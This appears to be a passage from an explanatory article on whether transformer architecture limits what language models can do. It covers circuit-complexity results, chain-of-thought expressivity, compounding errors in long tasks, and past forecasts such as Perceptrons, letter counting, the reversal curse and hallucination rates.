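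The task closest to a single negation was computing the parity of two or three bits in a longer string. When the relevant positions were the same in every example, small transformers sometimes learned it, but at each length from 64 bits up, at most one run in 25 succeeded. When the positions were instead given in the input, so that the network had to look up the bits before combining them, training failed. This version counts as easy under AC0, TC0, MPC, BAPO and sensitivity. A problem can involve very few bits and still be hard to learn from random examples. Sentences offer more help than random bits do, and BERT did learn a simple form of negation from labelled sentences.

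Even the label "easy" can depend on the set-up. The C-RASP program in the worked example handles one type of bracket at any depth. In the experiment at matching lengths, transformers solved this task only up to 64 pairs of brackets, so it counted as hard. In the experiment with longer inputs, it counted as easy because one of five runs succeeded in one of the 27 combinations. The successful network had no position encoding, only a marker at the start of the text, much like the transformers that Yang and Chiang translate their programs into.

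### Pretrained models behave differently

With reasoning off, the pretrained models solved only two kinds of task at the greatest length: checking whether every bit in a string was a one, and checking whether a list contained a given edge. For these models, C-RASP predicted 12 of 17 tasks correctly. Assuming that the models would fail every task on long inputs, which requires no knowledge of transformers, would have been correct for 15, more than any of the seven theories.

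The four bracket tasks explain some of that gap. For these, the models had to list every symbol that could legally come next at each point in the string, and one mistake anywhere made the whole answer wrong. A string with 128 pairs of brackets requires 257 lists. Failures may reflect the difficulty of this format more than the difficulty of brackets. Without these tasks, C-RASP and the baseline each predict 11 of the remaining 13 results correctly, so C-RASP still does no better than predicting failure on every task.

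The theories also can't explain the differences between large and small models. The four-layer transformers learned both majority and reading the symbol at a given position, but the large pretrained models failed at both tasks on long inputs, after some success on short ones. The large models have many more layers and heads, so a limit on what transformers can express is not a plausible reason for their failure. On the edge task, the large models succeeded where the small ones had failed.

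This comparison doesn't show that small transformers are better at counting in general. Each trained on a single task, with up to 65,536 examples and one token per bit. The pretrained models had to work from a description and three examples, with whatever methods they had learned from ordinary text. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models' tokenizers, training data and post-training all affect the results, and that a theory of language models will have to take these into account.

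The results also changed when a model could reason before answering. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning at a medium setting, and it solved most of the tasks up to the greatest length tested. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions were all ones. Some of the addition failures came from a limit on response length. GPT-5 reached that limit in 3 to 25 percent of cases, depending on how the researchers presented the numbers, and they counted those cases as wrong.

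GPT-5's successes included parity and both path tasks, which every applicable theory had classed as hard. These results don't refute the theorems, because the theorems cover a single forward pass and GPT-5 used many.

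## What happens to those limits when a model reasons step by step?

GPT-5 solved parity on 128 bits with reasoning on. Each forward pass could use what earlier passes had written, which changes what the passes can compute together.

### Parity as a running tally

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the pass cannot build on a result that first appears at the last layer. But if the model writes that result as a token, the next pass can use it from the first layer onward.

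Suppose a model goes through the string 10110100 bit by bit and, after each bit, writes down whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally written | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | even | even |

The last entry is the answer. The model can compute each entry from just the previous entry and the next bit, flipping the tally only if the bit is a one. This operation is "exclusive or", which two MLP units can compute. The zigzag that computes parity in a single pass needs a unit for every bit, whereas the tally reuses the same two units at every step. Each step is also less sensitive than the single-pass computation, because an entry depends on two symbols rather than the whole string.

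In a model with 32 layers, eight passes in a row allow a calculation up to 256 layers deep. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the general rule that a model's depth limits how many operations can build on one another without a chain of thought, but that this number can grow to $T$ when the model writes $T$ steps.

### How many steps are enough?

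Theorists measure the power of such a system against a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to fixed rules. Turing machines can carry out any algorithm, so a system that can simulate all of them can too. Theorists call a system with this ability Turing-complete. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete, and *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes this as the first formal proof. The transformer in their proof differed from the design of current chatbots and used unusual position encodings.

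*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved a similar result for a design much closer to a chatbot's. It showed that a model with this design can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t$ tokens. Each token records what the machine just did, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

It is hard to tell what a given cell of the tape now contains, because the tape exists only as a record of past changes. An attention head can average all the moves so far, which gives the machine's position divided by the number of steps. Cell 3 appears as 3/10 at step 10 but as 3/20 at step 20, so a direct comparison would miss the match. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each fraction with one divided by the number of steps, then rescale the resulting vector to length one. Since (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction,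 they become identical. Layer normalization, which ordinary transformers contain, does nearly the same rescaling.

What a transformer can do depends on how many tokens it may write for an input of length $n$. Most of the claims here about what transformers cannot do rest on unproved but widely believed conjectures.

| Tokens written | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| None | Only tasks in TC0 |
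| Proportional to $\log n$ | Little more; finding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph is still out of reach |
| Proportional to $n$ | Simulating any machine with a fixed number of states, such as the parity tally |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Finding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

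Some limits therefore remain. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic number would be about 10 tokens of reasoning, while a quadratic number would be about a million, which is a lot for a large model to generate. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite work that calculates the minimum number of steps for particular problems.

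The proofs use idealized attention and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that very coarse numbers are enough. The network's weights take only three values, but the number of layers it needs grows slowly (logarithmically) with the maximum number of steps.

### Learning a method that works at any length

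These results show what a transformer can express, but training may not find the weights that express it. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which tasks a transformer can learn from short chains of thought and still do correctly with longer ones. They assumed an idealized training procedure that favours simple solutions. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, success at greater lengths can be guaranteed only for tasks in TC0, the class that already limits a single pass without a chain of thought.

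The obstacles are copying text with repeated symbols and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Veitsman and colleagues ran into much the same problems in their string experiments. Even the parity tally has a similar difficulty. To write its 57th entry, a model has to find the 57th bit, and the method it learned for finding positions in short strings may not work on long ones.

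Kraus and colleagues designed a different chain of thought for parity. For the input 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more entry than there are ones in the input. The model only has to compare two counts, which attention does well, and never has to look up a position. Small transformers trained with this format on inputs of length up to 30 were still accurate at length 60. The same networks failed at the longer lengths when trained on an ordinary chain of thought.

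For harder tasks, the researchers put a unique label, or signpost, after each input symbol so that the chain can refer to each symbol by its label. They proved that with an unlimited supply of labels, transformers can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length. Real vocabularies are finite, but a context window of $N$ tokens needs only $N/2$ labels. In experiments, signposts helped small transformers evaluate longer formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", a task that theorists believe lies outside TC0. Signposts also helped three pretrained models, including Llama 3.3 70B, when the researchers used ordinary numbers as labels in the prompt. So how far a learned method extends depends partly on how the model writes out its reasoning, which developers can change through training.

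### What post-training added

A model that could solve a problem by writing 1,000 careful steps may still write three sentences and guess. PaLM reasoned step by step through negated questions only when the prompt included a worked example. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since produced models that write long chains of thought with few mistakes, even without an example in the prompt.

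In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how many numbers a model could add up in one reply. They gave each model a list that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of many five-letter words, then a series of those words whose numbers it had to add up. The model didn't need to plan or know any facts, so the test measured only whether it could carry out a simple procedure. The researchers looked for the longest series that each model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy.

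DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed with only four words. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason first, managed more than 100. The figure was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. The gap between the two DeepSeek models reflects both the written reasoning and the training. Chains of thought also helped models without such training, but they helped most in models that had it.

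Reinforcement learning may have taught these models something new or made an occasional ability dependable, but the difference matters little for forecasts. In both cases, people use a network that runs repeatedly on its own text, so a theorem about a single pass covers only one step of the process.

### Do errors compound?

A longer chain also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this the basis of a well-known argument against systems that produce text one token at a time. On the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, defined $e$ as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

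$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated this conclusion in September 2025.

If a model makes an error in 0.1 percent of steps, it completes 1,000 steps correctly with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 percent. If it also notices and corrects 90 percent of its errors, only 0.01 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the probability of finishing with none rises to 90 percent.

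Correction at a fixed rate doesn't change the shape of the curve. The self-correcting model still falls to 37 percent, but it does so ten times later, at 10,000 steps. A further tenfold reduction in lasting errors would move that point to 100,000 steps. The formula implies that a model with any fixed error rate will eventually fail, but it doesn't determine whether this happens after a paragraph or after a year's work.

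The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't undo them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and examines whether these assumptions hold for real systems. The argument depends mostly on the claim that errors are irreversible. A chain of thought can contain a wrong sum followed by "wait, that should be 42" and still reach the right answer, so a wrong token doesn't necessarily rule out a correct answer.

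LeCun also argued in the interview that a model's reasoning is primitive because it uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. He added that the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer. A model that has learned to write longer answers to harder problems therefore uses more computation on them.

### Success against task length

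Some results are worse than LeCun's formula predicts. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for the running total after each one, without a chain of thought. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models' error rate also rose as they went on.

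To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. So errors weren't independent, and one mistake made others more likely. This also happened in models with over 200 billion weights. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, so a model that sees wrong sums in its history tends to produce more of them.

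Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have optimized them for correct answers more than for likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they computed each answer afresh. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

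Results for agents, which take actions such as running commands, are more mixed. The research organization METR timed human experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. It found in early 2025, as summarized in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), that the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under about four minutes, but less than 10 percent of the time on tasks that took them over four hours. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR attributed this growth mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

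In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) pointed out that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, which is another form of LeCun's formula. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. Ord took this as a hint that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

In 2026 he changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his new conclusion that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Later analyses had fitted a more flexible curve,

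$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $s$ sets the time scale. The risk is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and declines if $\kappa$ is lower. One analysis put $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant risk implies success on 0.4 percent of eight-hour tasks. With $\kappa$ at 0.7, the figure is 5 percent.

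However, the same paper argues that such curves can't show how risk changes within a task, because tasks also differ from one another. Suppose an agent gets through each hour with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the other half. It completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks and about 22 percent of eight-hour ones. The hourly risk of failure seems to decline, although it is constant within every task. Running the same agent on the same tasks many times would help distinguish a real decline in risk from differences between tasks.

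The number of actions is also a poor measure of length. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, examined computer tasks that other researchers had generated automatically to test or train agents on long jobs. They limited how many turns an agent had to send commands and read the output. Of the tasks that models could solve, 94 percent needed at most three turns, because an agent could put most of its commands into one script.

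They then built 105 tasks in which each segment depends on what happened in the one before, and a run ends at the first failed segment. None of six current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of the tasks. Even a low failure rate compounds over a run. An agent with a 90 percent chance of passing each segment would get through six in a row only 53 percent of the time.

Agents also do badly when the rules allow recovery from mistakes. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time seldom recovered from an early mistake, even in simple, predictable environments. Agents that compared the consequences of several courses of action before choosing did recover. This supports LeCun's view that planning matters, but the researchers added this lookahead to language models rather than replacing them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that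 coding agents show measurable signs of trouble before they fail, and that failures cluster at a particular stage of a task.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason only appear to do so, because they fail once a puzzle becomes long enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high for small stacks but collapsed for larger ones.

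A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with $d$ disks takes at least $2^d - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. If a model makes an error that it never corrects in 0.1 percent of moves, it solves the puzzle 97 percent of the time with five disks, 88 percent with seven, 36 percent with ten and 2 percent with twelve. On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, this would look like a sudden collapse, although the error rate per move is the same at every size.

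Sinha and colleagues made a related objection. The models in the study followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so they evidently had the plan and more likely failed to carry it out.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested this more directly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a rule that specifies which disk to move at each turn, and asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They also labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorized solution would be useless. The models no longer had to find a method, but as the number of moves grew, their accuracy collapsed in the same way.

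So the collapse could happen even if the models understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues' observation still stands, and if reasoning includes reliably executing a known procedure, these models reasoned badly on long puzzles. The failure matters less in practice than it seems to, because the models can easily write a program that solves such puzzles.

### Two attempts to predict where accuracy drops

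Raju and Netrapalli also proposed a formula for accuracy on long, repetitive tasks. They suggest that attention puts a little weight on irrelevant tokens at every step, and that the resulting errors add up over the length of the text. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. If $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ a rate of noise and $q$ the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, accuracy is

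$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete version. When $q$ is 2, this reduces to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for $r = 0.0001$, next to LeCun's formula with the error rate that gives the same result at length 100.

| Length of task | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
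|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating error | 100 | 98 | 63 | 22 | 6 |
| Independent errors | 89 | 80 | 63 | 40 | 16 |

The new formula predicts near-perfect accuracy on short tasks and then a steeper fall as tasks get longer. It matched most of the results well across 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists, while the formula for independent errors did not. The new formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked again when the prompt specified exactly which procedure to use, so the model may have been switching methods at different lengths.

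The researchers chose $r$ and $q$ to fit each model and task, so the formula predicts the shape of the fall in accuracy but not where a new model will fail. A good fit is also only indirect evidence about what happens inside attention. Changing the prompt gives better evidence. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash tag each digit with its place in the number, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The tags work much like the signposts of Kraus and colleagues.

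Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, tried to calculate a threshold from the architecture itself. Their argument is a matter of counting. Because a model works with limited precision, it can distinguish only so many prompts of a given length, and each prompt leads to one output if the model always picks the likeliest token. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so beyond some point no prompt of that length will produce most of them. For a prompt of $m$ vectors, the threshold is

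$$n = \frac{d \,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}\, m$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, $r$ now stands for the largest size of an entry, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference the model can register, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 1,000 entries, 1,000 distinguishable values for each, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every prompt vector allows at most about 600 tokens of output.

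To test this, the researchers kept each model's weights fixed and searched for one to five input vectors that would make it reproduce a given text. The search usually succeeded for texts up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate dropped sharply. That length grew in proportion to the number of vectors, as the theory predicts. The calculated limit was 8 to 20 times too high in its simplest form and about 5 to 11 times too high after refinements. That is quite close for a calculation that ignores training, but it gives only the limit's order of magnitude.

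The researchers also link the theory to copying. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols, and accuracy fell abruptly on longer strings. The counting argument probably doesn't explain this drop. In copying, the prompt grows with the output, so the limit that applies is the one for prompts of any length, which for the same example model is a number with more than 3,000 digits. A simpler explanation is that the models were trained only on short strings.

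### What models do without writing

A limit on depth should be easiest to see when a model can't write anything before its answer. In the word-adding task, Sinha and colleagues found that no model answering directly could reliably add more than six numbers. The models they tested this way included Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

Yet depth doesn't explain why the limit is so low. These models have dozens of layers, and addition doesn't have to be done one step at a time, because a network can look up all the numbers at once and combine them. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results describe current models and might change with fine-tuning. The models apparently hadn't learned the parallel method their design allows.

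The input can supply some of the intermediate results that a model would otherwise work out in a chain of thought. Kraus and colleagues gave three models a program that repeatedly assigns values to variables and asked for the final values without any reasoning. All three did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, as in "node_b: 1 -> 0", because they no longer had to find the latest of several assignments.

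Models also seem to plan only a short way ahead internally. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict later reasoning from a model's internal vectors and found a short planning horizon. If models do plan this way, a written chain of thought usually isn't a report of a solution the model has already worked out.

Single-pass performance is still improving. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition math problems immediately. It got 45 percent right, and 51 percent when the prompt included meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it adds no depth because it doesn't carry results from the last layer back to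 the first.

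## How have other forecasts from architecture turned out?

People have forecast the limits of neural networks from their design since the 1960s. Several well-known forecasts since 2021 have been about language models, covering spelling, memory, unlikely text, made-up facts and reasoning. Few were simply right or wrong. Most started from a true observation about some network and drew a conclusion that went well beyond it.

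### Perceptrons and parity

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1957. In the version they analyzed, each unit in the first layer computes a fixed function of some of the input bits. An output unit multiplies the results by adjustable weights, adds them up and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero.

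Minsky and Papert proved that such a network can compute parity on $n$ bits only if at least one first-layer unit looks at all $n$ of them. To see why, suppose no unit looks at more than $k$ bits, and average the total over every way of reordering the input. Reordering never changes the parity, so the averaged total still gives the right answer. But it now depends only on the number of ones, $c$, and it turns out to be a polynomial of degree at most $k$:

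$$T(c) = a_0 + a_1 c + a_2 c^2 + \dots + a_k c^k$$

For parity, $T$ must be above zero when $c$ is odd and at or below zero when $c$ is even, so it must switch between the two $n$ times as $c$ goes from 0 to $n$. A polynomial of degree $k$ can switch at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$. With two bits, parity is "exclusive or", which a single linear unit can't compute.

Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and it helped discourage US agencies from funding them. Minsky and Papert had themselves written that they expected an extension to several layers to be sterile, though they called this an intuitive judgment and invited others to test it.

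That judgment was wrong. In 1969 researchers had no good way to train the layers between input and output. In the 1980s they used backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error, to train networks with several layers on exclusive or and small parity problems. Minsky and Papert replied to their critics in a chapter they added to the 1988 edition.

The theorem still holds, including for modern networks. In the zigzag circuit for eight-bit parity, attention gives every MLP unit the count of ones, so each unit depends on all eight bits. The mistake was to extend a proof about one kind of network to networks with trained intermediate layers. Parity remained hard to learn, though, as the four-layer transformers that failed on eight bits show.

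### Letters hidden inside tokens

By 2024, a popular way to show a chatbot's weaknesses was to ask how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the usual explanation for the wrong answers, which is that the model never receives the word as a series of letters. A tokenizer might split it into "st", "raw" and "berry".

This is true, and post-training doesn't normally change the tokenizer. But this would stop models from counting letters only if they also couldn't learn which letters each token contains. Ordinary text has a lot of information about spelling, in dictionaries, word games, typing errors and names that people spell out. A model could learn from it that "berry" contains two r's, much as it learns that berries are fruit.

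Researchers have checked where the errors occur. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o often failed when asked to count the r's in 7,790 English words. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word. The paper considers three explanations:

- The model may not know that a token such as "berry" contains the letter twice.
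- It may know the letters in each token but fail to add them up.
- It may answer "zero" or "one" out of habit, because most letters occur in a word once or not at all.

The paper concludes that the main problem is counting, and that tokenization does not play a fundamental role. *CharBench* (2025) similarly found that accuracy on counting questions depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred, and less on how the tokenizer had split the word.

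These results count against the simplest version of the argument, because a model with no access to spelling should also have trouble telling whether a word contains an "r" at all. But tokenization may still make counting harder. With one token per letter, an attention head could measure the share of r's directly, whereas a model that receives "berry" as one token first has to recall which letters it contains.

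A model can remove this disadvantage by spelling the word out. If it writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter is usually its own token, and the model can keep a running count as it does with parity. The tokenizer may still limit what a model can do in one pass, before it writes anything.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly but could still fail on slight variations. Google's Gemini answered incorrectly when the word was misspelled with an extra "r" and the question included a distracting parenthesis. These few examples came from deliberate attempts to find failures, so they don't show how often the models fail, and the models are now a year old.

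The same paper presents signs that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If they did, a correct answer to that question is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they tested this with facts about invented celebrities, so that the models couldn't already know the answers from pretraining. For some celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others the description came first.

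After fine-tuning on these sentences, the models were no more likely to complete a reversed sentence, such as "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is", with the right name than with random words.

The training objective may explain this. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the film's title more likely after her name, but it doesn't reward the model for making her name more likely after the title. A person would normally store both orders as one fact, but next-word training doesn't require the model to do so.

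If this account is right, training a model differently should help, and it did. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Meta's Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 percent and Llama scored zero. GLM also uses attention somewhat differently, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the training objective caused the gap. But a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points, so its failure wasn't permanent.

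Training on more ordinary text helps less. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens because a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. Web pages state the link between a famous actor and the actor's mother in both directions, but a minor composer may appear in only one sentence.

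Their solution was to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". With the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks. When trained on the same texts as ordinary models, and so on twice as many tokens, they also did better on standard tests.

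The reversal curse has held up as a claim about left-to-right training on facts that appear in only one order. Standard pretraining still works this way, so we should expect similar gaps in current models. The curse was never a good argument that transformers can't represent a fact in both directions. It also matters less for a chatbot that can search the web, because a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its context.

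### Likely answers and unlikely ones

McCoy and colleagues (2023) made a more successful forecast in *Embers of Autoregression*. They derived three predictions from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word, and then tested them. One was that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. If each letter stands for the one before it in the alphabet, "dbu" means "cat". Each coded message has one right answer, whether or not the decoded text makes sense. McCoy and colleagues chose ciphers partly because they expected the models to make mistakes on such rare text.

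Bayes' rule shows how likelihood could affect the result. Suppose the model is choosing between the right word and a similar wrong one:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{input})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{input})} = \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{input} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the coded letters favour the right word, given how well the model can read them. The second measures how much more common the right word is than the wrong one in such a position. If the letters favour the right word by 20 to 1 and it is also 10 times as common, the odds are 200 to 1 in its favour. If it is only a hundredth as common, the odds are 5 to 1 against it, and the model will probably write the wrong word. A perfect decoder would rule out the wrong word completely, so the second factor would have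 no effect.

The tests supported the predictions. Accuracy varied substantially with how probable the example was and with how common the task was.

OpenAI then released o1, a model trained specifically to reason, and the researchers repeated the tests. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks but was still substantially more accurate when the correct output was probable. It also wrote more tokens before answering when the output was improbable or the task was a rare variant, which suggests that these cases were harder for it.

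The formula can account for both findings. If careful decoding raises the evidence for the right word from 20 to 1 to 10,000 to 1, the odds in the two examples become 100,000 to 1 and 100 to 1. The model then gets both right nearly every time, but the unlikely word still has lower odds.

o1 is now two years old, so these results can't show how large the effect is in current models. But similar effects appear in newer ones. When Yoon and colleagues asked models what is not the capital of India, the models ignored the "not" more often if they had been more confident of their answer to the question without it.

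McCoy and colleagues predicted which cases would be harder for models, not which would be impossible, so post-training could improve the scores a great deal without contradicting the forecast. They based this forecast on the training objective, and expected the objective's influence to last only as long as training still included next-word prediction, as they thought o1's probably did.

### Does next-token prediction make hallucination inevitable?

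A language model hallucinates when it states plausible falsehoods as fact. A common argument is that this can't be fixed, because language models are trained to produce likely text, and a likely sentence need not be true. LeCun's argument about compounding errors is related.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) states a version of the argument mathematically. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in the training text appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about a fifth of the birthdays in fresh text from the same source will be new to the model. A calibrated model must give unseen birthdays about that much probability. But the training text doesn't show which date belongs to which of these people, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

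The proof makes some strong assumptions. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the model generates statements without a prompt, and a statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the documents the training text comes from. The framework has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the analysis to models that respond to prompts. They show that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if every training text were correct. Their analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on the transformer, and it also covers systems that reason or search for information. If they are right, a different architecture trained with the same objectives would have the same problem, so the errors are poor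 evidence against this design.

The result is also consistent with a chatbot that never states falsehoods. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would state none, but it would be useless. A better one could answer when it knows and decline when it doesn't. Such a model would no longer imitate the frequencies in its training text, so the 2023 proof wouldn't apply to it.

Whether post-training produces such a model depends on what it rewards. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, which is always at least as good as declining. If a wrong answer instead costs a point, guessing earns

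$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

and is worthwhile only when $p$ is above one half. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made this point when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers. At the time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a correct one.

The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, this is the share of false answers among all responses that were not correct:

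$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer. In autumn 2026 it was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In November it was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks that model second in factual knowledge.

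Two models can each get 60 of 100 questions right but differ in how often they give false answers to the other 40. A model that does so 59 percent of the time gives about 24 false answers, while one that does so 4 percent of the time gives one or two. Both rates come from systems that write text token by token, so next-token prediction can't by itself determine how often a model makes things up.

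The rate can also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that it had fallen from 92 percent to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent in November 2025, and less than a year later Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent. Artificial Analysis removed some easy questions from the test in October 2026, so comparisons across that date are rough. The rise from 51 to 59 percent between two versions of Astra, for example, may not mean that the newer one guesses more.

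A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining questions that it could have answered, so a low rate may mean fewer right answers. The published overall scores, which are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, allow a rough check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right and scored 46, so it must have got about 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which implies that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable, but less than a quarter as many wrong ones.

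The mathematical argument therefore holds for a calibrated model that always produces a statement. It does not imply that chatbots must keep making things up at a high rate, and the best models of late 2026 are counterexamples to that forecast. However, the rate is still 4 percent, and the test covers short factual questions, not long reports or legal documents.

### "They cannot reason" and "they cannot find anything new"

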